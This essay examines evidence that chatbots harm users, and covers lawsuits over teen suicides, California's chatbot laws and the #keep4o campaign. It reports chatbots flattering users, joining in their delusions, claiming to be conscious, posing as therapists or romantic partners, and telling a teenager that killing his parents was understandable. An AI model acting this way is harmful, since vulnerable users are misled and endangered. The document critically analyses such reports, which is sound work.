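Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare cases of what the researchers call "reality distortion", according to a Sky News report quoted by Irish Tech News. In a sample that large, something that happens in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 150 times. However, counting affected conversations does not show how many people were affected. One participant in the Stanford study had 984 conversations. If only ten were delusional, about 1% of that person's conversations would count as affected, even though the person was seriously unwell.

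### Why neither number proves cause

The Human Line Project's 414 cases are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users, out of 800 million a week, without knowing what each number measures.

- In one, 0.07% of users would show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist. ChatGPT has caused none of the 560,000 cases.
- In the other, only 0.06% would, which is 480,000 people. ChatGPT has caused the remaining 80,000 cases.

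OpenAI would publish the same percentage whether ChatGPT was harmless or harmed people in the way described, and the Human Line Project could find 414 cases either way. If ChatGPT was harmless, the project would need to find only about one in 1,350 of the people who were ill anyway, some of whom would sincerely blame the chatbot they were using. If ChatGPT did cause harm, the project has found about half a percent of the people it harmed.

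The 414 cases help show what these episodes look like and which chatbot behaviour deserves testing. OpenAI's percentage is useful for estimating how many users may need help in a given week. Estimating how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT requires a comparison.

One option is to compare people's weeks of heavy chatbot use with their other weeks, as researchers in Taiwan did with a flu vaccine. This works less well for chatbots. Illness doesn't usually determine when a child is vaccinated, but someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and talks more, so heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of the episode.

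A randomized test would be better. A company could give a less flattering model to 10 million users chosen at random and leave another 10 million with the old one. At OpenAI's rate, about 7,000 people a week in the unchanged group would show signs of psychosis or mania. If flattery causes a tenth of those cases, the other group would have about 6,300, a difference far too large to be chance. The company would need to check that people hadn't just become less willing to confide in a less friendly chatbot, ideally by looking at hospital admissions as well. Only the companies can run a test this large, and they have the most to lose from the result.

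### Prior illness and coincidence

Sceptics can point out that psychosis existed before chatbots and that people have long included new technology in their delusions. A psychiatric paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and nobody concludes from this that the machines of that period caused schizophrenia.

Coincidence could also produce many cases. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year, whatever software they use, 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would do so. If only one user in 100 talks to ChatGPT for hours at a time, 2,000 of those heavy users would become ill each year by coincidence, several times the number of cases the Human Line Project has collected.

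Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems. But he says there is evidence that they can also happen to people without such problems, typically after they spend hours with a chatbot and go without company, sleep and even food, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Lack of sleep can itself bring on psychosis or mania, so a chatbot might do harm by keeping someone up all night, even if nothing it wrote was especially strange.

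The logs are a stronger reply to the sceptics. The patients of 1919 had to imagine their machine's intentions, whereas ChatGPT's messages to users included claims that it was conscious and that their discoveries were real. One user in the Stanford study formed a theory about seeing the future from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Brooks's belief ended when another chatbot contradicted it, which suggests that ChatGPT's agreement had been sustaining it. It also suggests that Brooks may not have been psychotic, since psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Moore and colleagues avoid the popular term "AI psychosis" partly because it implies a diagnosis that many of these people never received.

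Prior illness doesn't excuse the product either. A drug that triggers seizures in people with epilepsy needs a warning even if it is harmless to everyone else. But a chatbot might bring forward an episode of psychosis, or supply the subject of the delusions, without changing whether the person eventually becomes ill. The whooping-cough vaccine can similarly bring forward the first seizures in children who already have Dravet syndrome.

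Chatbots have very likely worsened some people's delusions and fairly likely started some, but the evidence so far gives almost no idea how many people this has happened to. Chatbots may also improve some people's mental health. In one randomized trial, people who used a chatbot built for therapy had larger reductions in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders than people on a waiting list. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a recent review that links heavy emotional use of chatbots to serious harm but also mentions short-term relief from loneliness.

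### What has changed so far

OpenAI withdrew an unusually sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Brisson had started the group just a month earlier, so it probably had little influence on that decision. The withdrawal didn't solve the problem, since Brooks's delusions began in May. In August OpenAI described further changes, including referrals to crisis lines and human review of some conversations that suggest a risk of physical harm. Anthropic has also added restrictions to Claude.

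It's hard to separate the group's influence on these decisions from that of news coverage and the lawsuits over users' deaths. It's also unclear how well the changes worked. Among the messages in the Stanford study that researchers could match to a model, most came from GPT-4o, which some users later campaigned to keep, and 11.8% came from its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 also flattered users and joined in their delusions, but the researchers didn't have enough data to tell whether it was any better than GPT-4o. Companies have since released several newer models.

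In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers, demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter isn't legally binding, but its signatories can sue companies that ignore their demands. Like members of the Human Line Project, the attorneys general blamed what the chatbots write, and not only the users' state of mind.

Moore and colleagues want general-purpose chatbots to stop claiming sentience or expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. The ban on claiming sentience seems easy to justify, at least outside fiction the user has asked for. The ban on affection would have a bigger downside, because many people enjoy a friendly chatbot without being harmed, and the study can't show how much harm the ban would prevent. The researchers also ask companies to give independent scientists anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases.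 That would help, but the data should also include ordinary conversations, or the scientists will again have nothing to compare those cases with.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

Campaigners have also helped decide what scientists should study. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the psychologists Zak Stein and Mitch Prinstein began discussing a research coalition in September 2025 with the Human Change Foundation and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticizes the technology industry. Stein founded the coalition with their support and that of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. Fairplay (2026) does not list the Human Line Project among the founding partners.

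Fairplay announced the launch of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition in February 2026. In the same announcement, it promoted a model bill to regulate chatbots, which it had released with more than 70 other organizations. The coalition has since dropped "Harms" from its name.

It held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina. The organizers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and lawyers, parents and advocacy groups also came, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the two organizations behind the November lawsuits, sent representatives. Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

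- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships
- emotions and identity
- dependence on chatbots
- how people judge information
- the development of children and teenagers

They also planned shared research facilities, a regularly updated review of the evidence, and help with funding and publicity for researchers and non-profit policy groups.

The campaigners' involvement has a drawback. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency" before anyone had established how many people chatbots make ill. Organizations that have already asked legislators to restrict a product may find it awkward to publicize a study that clears it. In its own review of the evidence, the coalition openly describes the project as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

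But the seven topics are sensible, and most are neutral enough that a study could find benefits as well as harm. Groups with less of a stake in the outcome want similar work. A World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended tracking long-term effects such as emotional dependence, and said governments should consider all generative AI, not just products sold for mental health. Twenty researchers writing in The Lancet Psychiatry in July called for comparative trials and standard safety tests of AI in mental health care.

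The coalition is also collecting stories from adults who have noticed significant changes in themselves or someone they know after prolonged chatbot use. Experts quoted in University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* direct people to the coalition. However many stories arrive, they will have the same limits as Brisson's form. The Center for Humane Technology has a more promising project. It is asking researchers what chatbot data they need so that it can design an independent system for sharing it. If that system included the conversations of people who stayed well, researchers could then compare those people with the Human Line Project's members.

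## Bereaved parents, chatbot lawsuits and new laws

In October 2024, five months before the Human Line Project began, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with them. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia says that his chatbot posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and never told him to talk to a human when he confided suicidal thoughts. Hers was the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed some of the technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

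A mother in Texas sued Character.AI that December. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), she describes how her autistic teenage son became paranoid, stopped eating and harmed himself within months of downloading the app. On his phone she found messages from chatbots telling him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She says Garcia, who brought the first case, gave her the courage to sue.

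Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he died that April. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for his death.

Garcia and A.F. testified to a US Senate subcommittee three weeks after the Raines sued. Both asked for safety testing. Garcia also wanted Congress to ban romantic conversations between chatbots and children, and to let parents see their children's data. A.F. wanted families to keep the right to sue in open court.

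Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, runs Tech Justice Law, one of the two organizations behind the November 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI. About 250 people have contacted Tech Justice Law about chatbot harms since May 2024, and roughly 80% were men, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). Adding this figure to the Human Line Project's 414 cases would probably count some people twice. Publicity about lawsuits also brings in more reports, as it did with Essure.

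### What lawsuits bring out

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A family may already have the conversations, as A.F. did, but it won't have the company's records of how it designed the chatbot, what tests it ran and which warnings it ignored.

The Raine case shows why those records matter. ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, wrote to OpenAI amid reports that the company had eased ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing self-harm a few months before Adam died, according to Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen*. Unlike chat logs, internal documents could show who made that decision and what they knew about the risk.

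A company can avoid most of this by getting the case dismissed early. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its chatbots' messages as speech. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence and let Garcia's case continue under product liability, the law on defective goods, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Product liability cases are largely about design, so the family's lawyers have good reason to ask for design documents.

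Evidence obtained in discovery doesn't necessarily become public. Through her lawsuit, Garcia learned that Sewell had written more messages in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers read them, but she could not, because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets. It is hard to see how a boy's last messages could be a trade secret, though a chatbot's hidden instructions might be.

Some families never reach discovery. Character.AI argued that A.F.'s son, at 15, had accepted terms that required arbitration, a private process outside the courts, and capped the company's liability at $100. A.F. says the company threatened years of appeals if the family refused arbitration, then declined to take part once they had filed for it.

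Discovery can also be hard on the family. A.F. says Character.AI made her son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. ParentsSOS accused OpenAI of intimidating the Raines. A company accused of causing a death is entitled to look for other causes, and a court can't judge causation properly unless the company does. But some parents with good evidence will decide not to sue if this is what suing involves.

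### The settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia, A.F. and other families in states including Colorado and New York. The court filings included no terms or admission of liability. In July the Bureau heard from a Character.AI spokesperson, who said the company and the families had "reached a comprehensive settlement of all claims" over alleged injuries to minors, and who also praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety.

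The public does not know whether the families obtained money, changes to the product or permission to publish documents. They had good reasons to settle, since A.F.'s family had spent two years in crisis and a trial might have taken several more. Unlike parents who use the vaccine compensation programme, they had to accuse someone of wrongdoing to get paid. But because the cases ended early, no jury heard experts argue about whether the chatbots caused the deaths, and no appeal court ruled on the free-speech defence.

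Garcia and A.F. had attached their complaints, each over 100 pages long, to their Senate testimony, so the settlements could not remove them from public view.

States have also sued, and a settlement with a family doesn't end a state's case. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts. That figure is a rough denominator for rates of harm, since one person may have several accounts and many accounts may be inactive. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

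### The auction of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its business, including users' conversations, up for sale. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general warned the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. They did not yet object to a particular sale.

In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the auction of users' chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included sexual conversations with children, and conversations in which users told "therapist" characters about suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged that user.

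By then the company had disclosed only one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before Character.AI chose it. The investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. On 24 November a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder for the auction, scheduled for 1 December. According to the states, the contract set no limits on what the buyer could do with the chats. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, which had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money.

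Character.AI's records cover millions of users who stayed well, the comparison group that the Stanford study of chat logs lacked. Scientists have no right to see these records, though an investment firm could bid for them. Publishing such intimate conversations would be wrong, and deleting the children's records would protect their privacy but destroy evidence about what happened to them. It would be better for a court to give the records to an independent custodian, which could let approved researchers analyse them without taking copies or learning anyone's name.

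### The first changes

OpenAI published a promise to do better on the day the Raines sued, according to *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* (Belanger, 2025), and soon announced parental controls. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, turn off features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The company may have been working on some of this already, but the timing strongly suggests that the lawsuit had some effect.

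In October 2025 Character.AI, which had once marketed its app for children as young as 12, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. The lawsuits were probably a major cause here too, though the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla had written. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to:

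- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and refer users in crisis to a helpline;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

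People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

The families' part in SB 243 is harder to isolate. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says the bill drew more attention after Adam Raine's death, but it also mentions leaked Meta documents that reportedly described the company's chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Newsom cited "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" when he signed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. Individual cases therefore influenced how he justified the law, and perhaps whether he signed it.

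Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He said the bill could amount to a total ban on these chatbots for minors, and promised to work on another bill the following year.

In Washington, Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act that October to ban AI companions for minors. ParentsSOS was campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, an older and broader bill.

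### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. After the veto, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, proposed a ballot measure to let California's voters pass similar rules directly. OpenAI proposed a rival measure. On 9 January 2026 the two organizations announced they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

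The joint measure would have required age checks, parental controls, yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and banned advertising aimed at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The state attorney general would have enforced it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*) that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters and parents, and that trust was essential to the "societal license to be able to operate".

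OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Three of OpenAI's lawyers had formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, the day before the announcement. Drug companies usually fund existing patient groups, but OpenAI created this one. The committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state on 22 January.

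The people the coalition approached did not see those words. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", according to a summary by Mysterium VPN, a privacy-software company, of the San Francisco Standard's investigation. The coalition's home page and list of members did not mention OpenAI either. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard considered vague but fairly uncontroversial. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but a local television station reported that the company was "joining forces" with it, as the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records.

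At least two groups withdrew when they found out about OpenAI's secret funding, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. One non-profit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin of Fairplay had refused to join, and said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it interacts with children.

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions. It had announced its support for the ballot measure in January and named itself in a public filing, but a small charity asked by email for its endorsement shouldn't have to search state records to learn who is paying. The omission also mattered more than it would have for most companies, because parents were suing OpenAI while it paid for a campaign in parents' name.

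Child-safety and privacy groups also objected to the measure itself. In March a coalition of them sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that signed the letter, says the measure offered protections that were too narrow and would have limited families' ability to sue. Padilla worried that legislators would struggle to update the rules, because the measure would have put them into the state constitution.

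By then OpenAI and Common Sense Media had put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, where the measure's framework became the starting point for a new bill.

### Adam's Law

California's legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 31 August 2026, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and most of it takes effect in July 2027.

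This law has the clearest link to the families of all the changes. It is named after Adam Raine, and the legislators who wrote it say they worked "side by side with families and children's advocates", according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. His parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". However, politicians have an obvious reason to credit bereaved parents, and OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, also claims some of the credit. In a letter urging Newsom to sign, OpenAI (2026) said the bill built on safety measures it had long supported, including its "leadership" on the ballot measure. OpenAI therefore helped design the framework for the law.

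The law requires companies to assess risks to children before they release a new chatbot. By default, a child can use one for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change that. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or using excessive flattery. A child harmed by a violation can sue for damages, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The ballot measure didn't include this right, so the groups that opposed it won better terms for families in this respect.

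Researchers did worse. A summer version of the bill would have given them access to anonymized audit data and let anyone who reported an incident to a company read other people's reports. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains neither provision. Full audit reports that reach the attorney general are confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary. Audits will take place every two years instead of every year, a change that Oakland Privacy, one of the groups that wanted a stronger bill, had also requested. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so a company of Character.AI's size would almost certainly have been exempt.

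The law does more to preserve individual records. A company must keep conversations that show a risk of self-harm for at least three years if it has warned a parent about that risk, or if it knows that a child died or was seriously hurt because of the conversations. A company that denies causing a death might argue that it has no such knowledge. Parents can still request their child's data under existing privacy rules, but the law does not clearly stop a company from calling the messages trade secrets, as Character.AI did.

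By January 2028 the attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. New York's legislature has also passed a chatbot bill, which borrows from one that some California campaigners preferred but Newsom vetoed.

### Objections to laws based on tragic cases

A law written after a few terrible deaths may address a cause that explains few of them. About half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, and 11% do so daily, according to figures that the Assembly committee cites. If 1,500 teenagers died by suicide in a year, about 165 of them would have been daily users even if chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, since lonely and distressed teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. More lawsuits therefore would not show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

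The families argue mostly from what the chatbots wrote. Garcia says that an adult who sent a child the sexual messages her son received would be in prison. This is a strong argument for the bans on sexual and romantic conversation and on encouraging self-harm, because a company has no good reason to allow such messages, whatever their effect on the number of suicides. The content of the messages gives much less support to the two-hour limit, which makes sense only if long use is itself harmful. A teenager who spends an evening revising with ChatGPT will reach the same limit as one who spends it in a romantic role-play, unless a parent has changed the setting.

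Industry groups made a similar point about general-purpose assistants. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information or productivity in a given week. Some also find emotional support there. The families' own lawyers worried about children who depended on Character.AI's chatbots when the company suddenly cut off their access. A.F. replies that seat belts did not stop people from making better cars. The analogy works for safeguards such as crisis referrals, but it is a poor defense of a ban, which takes the product away.

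Age checks create another problem, because a company can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. California uses a fairly mild method. A parent sets the child's age on a phone or computer, and the device tells each app only the user's age bracket, so nobody has to upload a passport. Children whose parents never set an age may be missed. A company can instead apply most of the child protections to everyone, but that would annoy adults. Belanger describes users who responded to OpenAI's parental controls by demanding "Treat us like adults".

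Parental alerts could endanger a child whose distress is about a parent. Adam's Law therefore exempts alerts that would risk serious harm to the child, and lets companies connect the child to a crisis line instead. But software has to make that judgement from a conversation, and it will sometimes get it wrong. Keeping children's most private messages for three years also means they could be stolen. The law bans companies from selling the messages, but only from July 2027, too late to have stopped Character.AI's auction.

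TechNet, an industry group, argued that California should see whether SB 243 worked before adding more rules. TechNet was right that nobody could tell yet, since companies don't have to send their first reports until July 2027. But many children will use chatbots in the meantime. It would have been more sensible to pass the new rules and require companies to share the data needed to test them, but the legislature removed the data-sharing requirement.

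### The Take It Down Act

Victims of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) had an easier case to make. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate turned an ordinary photograph of her into a fake nude and shared it. She and other victims campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

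Congress did not need a study to establish that the classmate had hurt Berry with the images, or that she would not have suffered the same injury without AI. Critics of the law worried about its remedy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that websites with only 48 hours to respond would take down lawful images without checking, and that people could use false requests to silence others.

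Parts of Adam's Law similarly avoid the question of cause. If a company fails to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in children, a prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or up to $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving that any child was hurt. A family that sues for damages must still prove that the violation caused actual harm.

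## ChatGPT users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, other ChatGPT users were demanding that the company bring back GPT-4o. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). It also generated most of the messages that researchers could match to a model in the Stanford study of delusional conversations. The users' campaign for access was much like that of the Duchenne families, except that the manufacturer opposed it.

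### Two removals

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested on X with the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within 48 hours, according to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "plenty of" notice before any future removal.

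In September, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched models mid-conversation. OpenAI confirmed that this could happen when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. People who used GPT-4o for company had therefore already lost some of their access to it. In late October Altman said there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did.

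OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time and liked the model's warmth. It added that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not say that GPT-4o was dangerous, although in August 2025 it had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

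The campaign objects that most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it, or up to 800,000 people. That is still a small minority, but it is a large number of people to give only 15 days' notice.

The campaign has continued since the removal. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). In October BlueBeba, a supporter, asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so users could run it without the company. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), quotes BlueBeba's complaint that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too outdated to keep but too valuable to release. Software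 developers can still pay to use GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### Why users wanted it back

Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a single post could give two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
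|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way GPT-4o wrote and responded | 31% |
| Users' rights, including the right to choose | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study or daily life | 11% |

The average account wrote ten posts, so the table's figures are not shares of people. Wu also checked the model's labelling of reasons on only 200 posts. Still, the table shows that the campaign was about more than companionship. One user with a chronic illness called GPT-4o "a lifeline", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. A petition, *Let Users Choose*, asked only for GPT-4o to return as an optional "legacy" model and said its signatories supported technological progress.

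Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied how users' private loss led them to claim rights. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the #Keep4o tag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people labelled each post and agreed that about 41% showed at least one of ten signs of dependence, such as relying on ChatGPT for work or treating it as a companion. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

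Lai also distinguished two kinds of protest. About 14% of posts protested the loss of a relationship, and about 16% claimed a right. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to claim a right (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to protest over a relationship. Among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% claimed a right. Lai concludes that people were grieving for a companion or a useful tool, and that OpenAI turned their grief into a collective protest by giving them no choice.

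That is plausible, but the 51.6% is only 16 posts out of 31, and ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts. Someone who complains of being "forced" is also close to claiming a right. The study can't show that fewer people would have protested if OpenAI had offered a choice. In its press release, the campaign nevertheless says Lai proved that the protest was "mathematically predictable", and that losing GPT-4o causes a neurological form of bereavement, although Lai analysed posts and collected no neurological data.

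### The survey for the attorneys general

The campaign's most ambitious evidence is *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), which two members prepared for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. They advertised the survey in December 2025 under the #keep4o tag and in a Reddit group for complaints about ChatGPT. They kept 645 responses after removing those from people who failed simple checks. Both members rely on GPT-4o themselves, which they disclose prominently. They also publish their analysis code and ask readers to look for bias.

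Of the GPT-4o users who reported a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. About 90% of current users with a condition had looked for a replacement, and 95% of those who looked had not found an adequate one. Among 78 autistic respondents, 87% said GPT-4o let them communicate without having to "translate" themselves.

These answers are good evidence that some disabled people found GPT-4o useful, and they suggest questions for researchers to test, such as whether a chatbot's predictability matters more than its intelligence. But the sample is self-selected, and people whom GPT-4o had made ill were unlikely to be following #keep4o. The American Foundation for the Blind ran a broader survey of disabled AI users, with a comparison sample of people without disabilities, which is a better way to learn what disabled users in general need.

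Respondents also rated their lives from 1 to 10 for three periods: before GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after August 2025. Current users with a condition reported an average rise of 4.1 points and then a fall of 4.1. Those without a condition reported a rise of 3.0 and a fall of 3.8, which would leave them worse off than before GPT-4o. The campaign blames OpenAI's changes for the fall, but a critic could use the same figures to argue that it is risky to depend on a chatbot. The figures are weak evidence for either argument, because respondents rated the earlier periods from memory in the middle of a protest.

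Duchesne and Xu are wrong to compare GPT-4o's benefits with those of antidepressants. Their figure shows that people who said they relied heavily on GPT-4o also tended to say their lives had improved more. But the survey had no comparable group that went without GPT-4o, whereas antidepressant trials have a placebo group.

The press release exaggerates further by claiming that 47% of surveyed users reported that their therapists viewed GPT-4o positively. The figure comes from 75 people who answered a follow-up question, so it represents about 35 people, and nobody asked the therapists.

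The survey's biggest gap is that its follow-up closed on 6 February 2026, a week before the final removal. It recorded people's fears about losing GPT-4o and their feelings about the earlier changes, but not what happened to them afterwards. Duchesne and Xu reached the follow-up group by email, so they could ask the same people again now. The case for restoring the model would be weaker if most of those who predicted catastrophe have recovered, but if many are still doing badly, regulators should take the claim of harm much more seriously.

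### The testimonies and the United Nations

One supporter collected the testimonies in an online archive called the 4o Resonance Library. It held more than 1,070 entries in February 2026 and more than 1,300 by May, according to the #Keep4o Community (2026). Contributors credit GPT-4o with helping them finish doctorates, start businesses and manage trauma. One says that irritable bowel syndrome that had lasted five years disappeared after two weeks with the model.

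The archive shows what people valued about GPT-4o, but it is as self-selected as the survey. Irritable bowel syndrome also comes and goes by itself, so GPT-4o may not have caused any reported improvement. Some of the claimed benefits might be harms. The campaign lists "medication reduced or eliminated" as a benefit, which is true only if the person no longer needed the medication.

The campaign also made a written submission to the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This put it in an official record but does not amount to an endorsement, because the UN accepted submissions through an open call. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the call, and the organizers mentioned some 1,600 written contributions at the opening session, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The submission may have had more influence on other users.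 In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user cites it in a plea to keep the model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Injured by the model or by its removal

Members of the Human Line Project say that chatbots, most often ChatGPT, made them or their relatives ill. Members of #keep4o say that OpenAI hurt them by taking GPT-4o away. Both are harmed-user communities, and a regulator that consulted only one would get a very misleading picture. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, counts both psychological dependency and grief over discontinued companions as harms, and finds that complaints about such grief were growing.

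The #keep4o users have a fair complaint. People who organized their work or their care around a product and can't find a substitute have lost something real, even if it was only software. OpenAI also encouraged the attachment. On the day GPT-4o launched, Altman posted the single word "her", apparently a reference to a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. An OpenAI employee later wrote that he hoped the model would die soon, which made it harder for users to believe the company was acting out of concern for them.

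The strongest reason for removing GPT-4o is how severe the harm can be. A suicide can't be reversed, and the victims may include people who never used the chatbot. In the follow-up survey, 94% of respondents said they would sign a waiver accepting responsibility for their own use. A waiver can't protect a user's relatives, and it means little if the person who signs it is already delusional.

Some critics treat the attachment itself as a sign that the model was unsafe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also disputes the claim that newer models have less empathy. The critics may be right about some users, but their argument is unreliable as a general rule. It treats every complaint about the model's removal as another reason to remove it, yet people also complain when they lose things that were good for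 them.

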